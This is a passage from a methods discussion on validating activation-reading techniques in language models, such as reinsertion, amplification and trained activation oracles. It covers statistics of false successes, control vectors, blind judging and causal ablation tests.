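Amplification may also be limited in what it can bring out. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors in a similar way to the Wikipedia topic vectors described earlier, then split each into a part that a few Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but when they added it to the model's activations and asked the model what thought it detected, the model often named the concept. When they added the remainder instead, the model rarely named it, even at several times the strength.

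If descriptions from reinsertion depend on the same small part of the vector that the Jacobian lens reads, amplifying the rest won't make it readable. The descriptions may then mostly restate in sentences what the lens lists. This is uncertain because Gurnee and colleagues added vectors to a user's message instead of replacing a placeholder with them.

The 500 two-hop questions would allow a direct comparison between amplified readings and the lenses. The experiment generated ten descriptions at each of about 640 combinations of layer and position, so taking a lens's top ten tokens at the same places would give it the same number of attempts. Testing only links with single-token names would remove the advantage descriptions have in using phrases. Running plain reinsertion at α = 1 and at several larger values would show whether amplification finds links that neither the lenses nor the unamplified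 vectors reveal.

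## Checking that a description comes from the vector

A fluent answer is no evidence of a successful reading, because a model that reads vectors answers almost every time, whether or not it can interpret the vector. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave several such readers the hidden state at the last token of 1,560 short texts and asked questions about each text. With plain reinsertion, Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.9% of the questions, but its answers scored only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. SelfIE answered 97.9% and scored 0.120, while three trained readers scored between 0.42 and 0.49. Plain reinsertion would probably do better on names, since a name is easier to recover from one vector than a whole passage.

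The person running the test is another source of error. Someone who has just typed "Diana, Princess of Wales" knows what to look for and will notice "Royalty Title of a Woman" more readily than several unrelated answers.

### A study with invented people

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether readers reveal anything beyond the source text and their own knowledge. The researchers call information privileged if it can be found in a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

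Their first experiment covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The source text mentioned the subject, and the reader had to supply the fact. Plain reinsertion received the vector of the last token, and a trained LatentQA reader received the vectors of all tokens. A baseline received no vectors, only the source text and the question. These are the average scores:

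| Model | Plain reinsertion | LatentQA reader | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

The baseline had the whole text, so its lead doesn't mean that plain reinsertion ignores the vector. If the reader outputs "dollar" after receiving a vector from "United States", the vector probably identified the country. But the reader may have supplied the currency itself, so the answer doesn't show that the model had retrieved it while processing the source text.

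Li and colleagues then trained models to reconstruct the source text from vectors in layer 15. With the vectors of all tokens, the reconstructions were nearly perfect. With only one vector, they kept the structure but changed details. For example, a team's move to Pizza Hut Park became a move to the Emirates Stadium. A model given only these rough reconstructions still scored higher on five of the six tasks than plain reinsertion from layer 15 into the first layer. On currencies, it scored 44%, compared with 11% for reinsertion.

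To separate the reader's knowledge from that of the model under study, they invented 72 people, each with a home country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They finetuned a copy of the model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews, and left the reader without this knowledge. The source prompt was just "My name is" and the person's name. This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

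- In the original version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and facts are all made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

When the facts fit the name, the text-only baseline guessed 36% of the countries and the LatentQA reader named 72%. On the fantasy version, every method scored zero on every question. The finetuned model had learned these facts, since it could complete 86% of the countries when prompted directly. The readers may have failed to extract the facts from the vectors, or the vectors for a bare name may not have contained them.

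On the shuffled version, plain reinsertion seemed to recover some real knowledge, with 24% on sports and 27% on board games. But it inserted each vector into all 32 layers in turn and counted a success if any of the 32 answers was right. Li and colleagues therefore gave a model without any vectors the same number of tries:

| Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
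| Plain reinsertion, 32 tries | 9% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| No vectors, 1 try | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| No vectors, 32 tries | 3% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 19% | 19% |

Extra tries explain most of the apparent success on sports and board games. The model without vectors scored close to plain reinsertion, but lower in every column where plain reinsertion scored above zero. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to answers that ran past the 20-token limit. A weak signal from the vectors could also explain it, although the difference between 19% and 27% is only about six people.

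A reader's description can also contradict what the model has learned. When the LatentQA reader read the model with the shuffled facts, it named the country that fit the person's name 94% of the time and the country the model had learned 3% of the time.

In the reverse experiment, the reader had information about the fantasy people and the model under study had none. A faithful reader would have scored zero, but plain reinsertion averaged 37%. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers and the reader again had 32 tries. The LatentQA reader had one try and still averaged 27%.

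Superscopes uses the same model to produce a vector and to describe it, so both runs can draw on the same learned information. A correct description of a famous person therefore can't show whether the information came from the run that produced the vector or the run that described it.

### What trained readers can recover

The best reply comes from tests of readers with broader training. *Activation Oracles*, a paper by researchers from Anthropic and other groups, uses its own version of the shuffled test with 100 people. Each reader was trained on the original model and applied to a finetuned copy, so the reader had no chance to learn the invented facts. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, although readers with less varied training did about as well there.

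These scores are low partly because the test is hard. The finetuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but were near chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. The vectors may therefore not represent the facts reliably. On a related dataset, a simple classifier trained on the vectors averaged only 25%.

Secret words provide similar evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied readers to twelve models finetuned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. The readers were trained only on the original models, but they named the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. They couldn't have copied it from the text, but hints there might have helped them guess it.

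A trained reader can therefore extract information from vectors that the text doesn't state. Individual answers are still unreliable, because the oracles often guess wrong and weren't trained to express uncertainty. The tests also don't show that an untrained reader can do this with amplification. But their design would work for amplification too, because one can use a reader that lacks the fact in question.

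### How repeated attempts produce false successes

If a wrong description passes a test with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent wrong descriptions passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each description has a 5% chance of being a false success, trying six amplifiers gives a 26% chance of at least one. Trying six amplifiers at each of seven layers makes 42 attempts and raises that chance to 88%. The two-hop experiment generated about 6,400 descriptions per question, so even a 0.1% chance per description would make at least one false success almost certain.

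Real attempts aren't independent, because they share a vector, a target prompt and a model that makes some guesses more often than others. Amplifiers of 12 and 15 also give the later blocks nearly the same direction. If all six amplifiers always produced the same description, the chance of a false success would stay at 5%. When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the chance for six attempts is between 5% and 26%.

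The shuffled people give a rough idea of how much this matters. Without vectors, the model named the right sport for 3% of people in one try. At that rate, 32 independent tries would have reached 62%. The actual result was 19%, about what seven independent tries would give. This estimate is very uncertain because the 3% represents only about two people.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of attempts. A 5% threshold becomes 0.83% for six attempts and 0.12% for 42. Li and colleagues used it when comparing methods on several tasks. The correction works however the attempts depend on one another, but it is too strict when they are similar, so it can reject correct readings.

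For amplification, running the whole search on control vectors is better. Each control goes through the same layers and amplifiers, and its best description is chosen in the same way and checked against the same pass criterion. If 30 of 200 controls pass, the search has a false-success rate of 15%, which already accounts for the dependence between attempts. For a single reading, we can compare its best score with the best scores of 99 controls. If the real vector were no different from the controls, it would beat all 99 only 1% of the time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the same idea when selecting SAE features. They shuffled their texts between groups 200 times and, each time, recorded the largest difference that any feature showed.

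### Step 1: Fix the amplifier rule in advance

Before generating any descriptions, the experimenter should write down the layers, the target prompt, the amplifiers, the number of answers at each amplifier, how to choose among the answers, and what counts as correct. Any tuning should use names other than those being tested. A choice made after seeing the descriptions is another attempt and should be counted as one, which is easy to forget.

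Small changes to the prompt or to how the computation is run can affect the results a lot. For a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, the model, under plain reinsertion, named the currency of the United Arab Emirates when prompted for the "official currency" and the peso when prompted for the "monetary unit". When Li and colleagues ran the plain method's jobs one after another instead of on separate processors, its average on Llama rose from 38% to 49%. An improvement of that size from amplification would need several repeated runs to be convincing.

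### Step 2: Give the baseline equal attempts

For a claim that amplification helps, the baseline is the same number of answers sampled at α = 1. For a claim that a vector reveals information that isn't in the source text, the baseline is a model that receives that text and the question. Both baselines should use the same limit on answer length and the same method for choosing an answer as the experiment they are compared with.

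A comparison should test both methods on the same names. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used, counts only the names on which exactly one method succeeded. Suppose amplification alone succeeded on 12 names and the baseline alone on 4. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so even this difference would be weak evidence that one method is better.

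### Step 3: Insert control vectors

Each control tests a different explanation for a correct description:

| What to insert | What a matching description would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing, leaving the placeholder as it was | The target prompt is enough to produce it |
| Random vectors of equal length | Any strong disturbance can produce it |
| Vectors from unrelated prompts | It is a default answer to vectors of this kind |
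| Vectors from the same token in other contexts | The last token is enough to produce it |

The lengths should be equal after amplification. For an MLP output, the vectors from other prompts should be MLP outputs from the same layer.

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) also uses each control to test one rival explanation. Random vectors of the right length reduced accuracy to zero, and assigning vectors to the wrong questions ruined the answers.

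One random vector isn't enough for a control. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits columns of a model's weights, reports a success rate of 30.82% for its edits and 3.13% for random columns of similar length. But it used only one random draw per setting, so it gives no estimate of how much the control's success rate would vary between draws.

Random vectors can also be too weak a control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with 50 random directions and found that the variety of words in the output fell by about a third. So a random vector may fail to produce "Royalty Title of a Woman" because it disrupts the model's answers in general. Vectors from unrelated prompts are a harder test because the model produced them itself and can often give some description of them.

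### Step 4: Judge the descriptions blind

One test is to mix the descriptions of real and control vectors, remove any sign of where they came from, and ask a judge to match each one to a source text. With four candidate texts, guessing is right 25% of the time. A judge who guesses would match 10 or more of 20 descriptions correctly only about 1.4% of the time.

The candidates need to be similar. Denamganaï (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) tested descriptions from one trained reader. The judge was the reader's own partner network, which turns descriptions back into vectors that can be compared with the original. The true description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions that differed from it in a single false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time (n = 35, standard error 6.7 points), which is hardly distinguishable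 from chance. So if the alternatives to Diana are a rock band and a television show, even a vague description could pass.

If the tester can list every possible answer in advance, the model can score each one instead of writing a description. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, recommend this for secret words. For free descriptions, they found that agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence. Those results come from trained readers, so an untrained reader would need its own calibration.

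### Step 5: Test the description causally

A description should predict what happens when someone changes the text or the model. For an SAE feature, generation scoring tests this on new texts written from the description, measuring the share that activate the feature. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* uses this score for its adapters. Generation scoring needs no existing examples of texts that activate the feature.

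The score needs a comparison, because some features are active on many kinds of text. If a feature is active on 60% of texts about royal titles and on 50% of texts written from an unrelated description, then "royal titles" explains little about the feature.

Generation scoring also misses descriptions that are too narrow. If a feature responds to all sports, texts written from the description "tennis" would activate it every time. Detection scoring can catch this, because a model has to use the description to pick out the existing texts that activate the feature. A model given "tennis" would miss the texts about football. In the adapter study, the adapters scored higher than the existing labels on generation but slightly lower on detection.

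The other causal test changes the model by removing the direction. If d is the vector scaled to length 1, the hidden state without it is

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Removing the vector's direction should then change the model's behavior in the way the description predicts, and more than removing control directions does. If nothing changes, the description may still be correct, because other parts of the model can compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen3 1.7B that behaved like this, though they subtracted a fixed amount of each direction instead of removing it exactly. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated answers, such as recipes, intact. Suppressing all three filled 7 of 72 outputs with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the hidden states equally.

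### Testing the "Wales" reading

A new test of the description "Royalty Title of a Woman" could use Jacobi and Niv's rule for MLP outputs, which selects the layer just before the first one where the plain description of the hidden state identifies Diana. The rule doesn't depend on any description of the MLP output. The tester would then set the amplifiers and run the same search on the controls.

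The most useful controls end in the same token. These are some possible results:

| Source of the control vector | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No vector, random vectors or unrelated names | A woman's royal title | The reading says nothing about the MLP output |
| "We spent the summer in Wales" | A woman's royal title | "Wales" alone is enough, so the reading doesn't show that the vector contains "Princess" |
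| "Diana, Goalkeeper of Wales" | A woman's royal title | The model associates Diana and Wales with royalty, whatever the text says |
| "Charles, Prince of Wales" | A man's royal title | The vector carries information from the earlier words, which supports the reading |

The goalkeeper example works like the one with the shuffled people, because the text contradicts what the model would guess. If the description of her mentioned sport, the original reading would be much more credible.

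Even if the reading passed all these controls, it would reveal nothing beyond the source prompt, which contains "Princess". But Jacobi and Niv's claim is about which part of the model adds this information. To test that claim, the tester should use the same rule to read the stream before the MLP, the attention block's output and the MLP outputs of neighboring layers. If they all produce a woman's royal title, that information isn't specific to this MLP output.

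The MLP output has no SAE feature to activate, so generation scoring needs a substitute for feature activation. A model could write new phrases that end in "Wales", some with women's royal titles, such as "Marta, Princess of Wales", and some without. The tester would record the MLP output for each phrase, subtract the average from it and from Diana's MLP output, and measure the cosine between the two. If the description is right, phrases with women's titles should have higher cosines than the others. If they don't, the description may come from some other part of the vector or from the model's own association.

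For the removal test, one could replace the MLP output at "Wales" with its average over many phrases ending in that word, then record the hidden state at "Wales" a few layers later and read it by plain reinsertion. This would work better than asking the model about Diana's title, because later tokens can still get the answer from "Princess", whereas the second run used for reinsertion receives only the recorded vector. If the title disappears more often than after a control replacement, the MLP output contributed it. If the title remains, attention or another MLP block probably supplied it as well, and the reading would describe something the MLP output contains but the model doesn't depend on.
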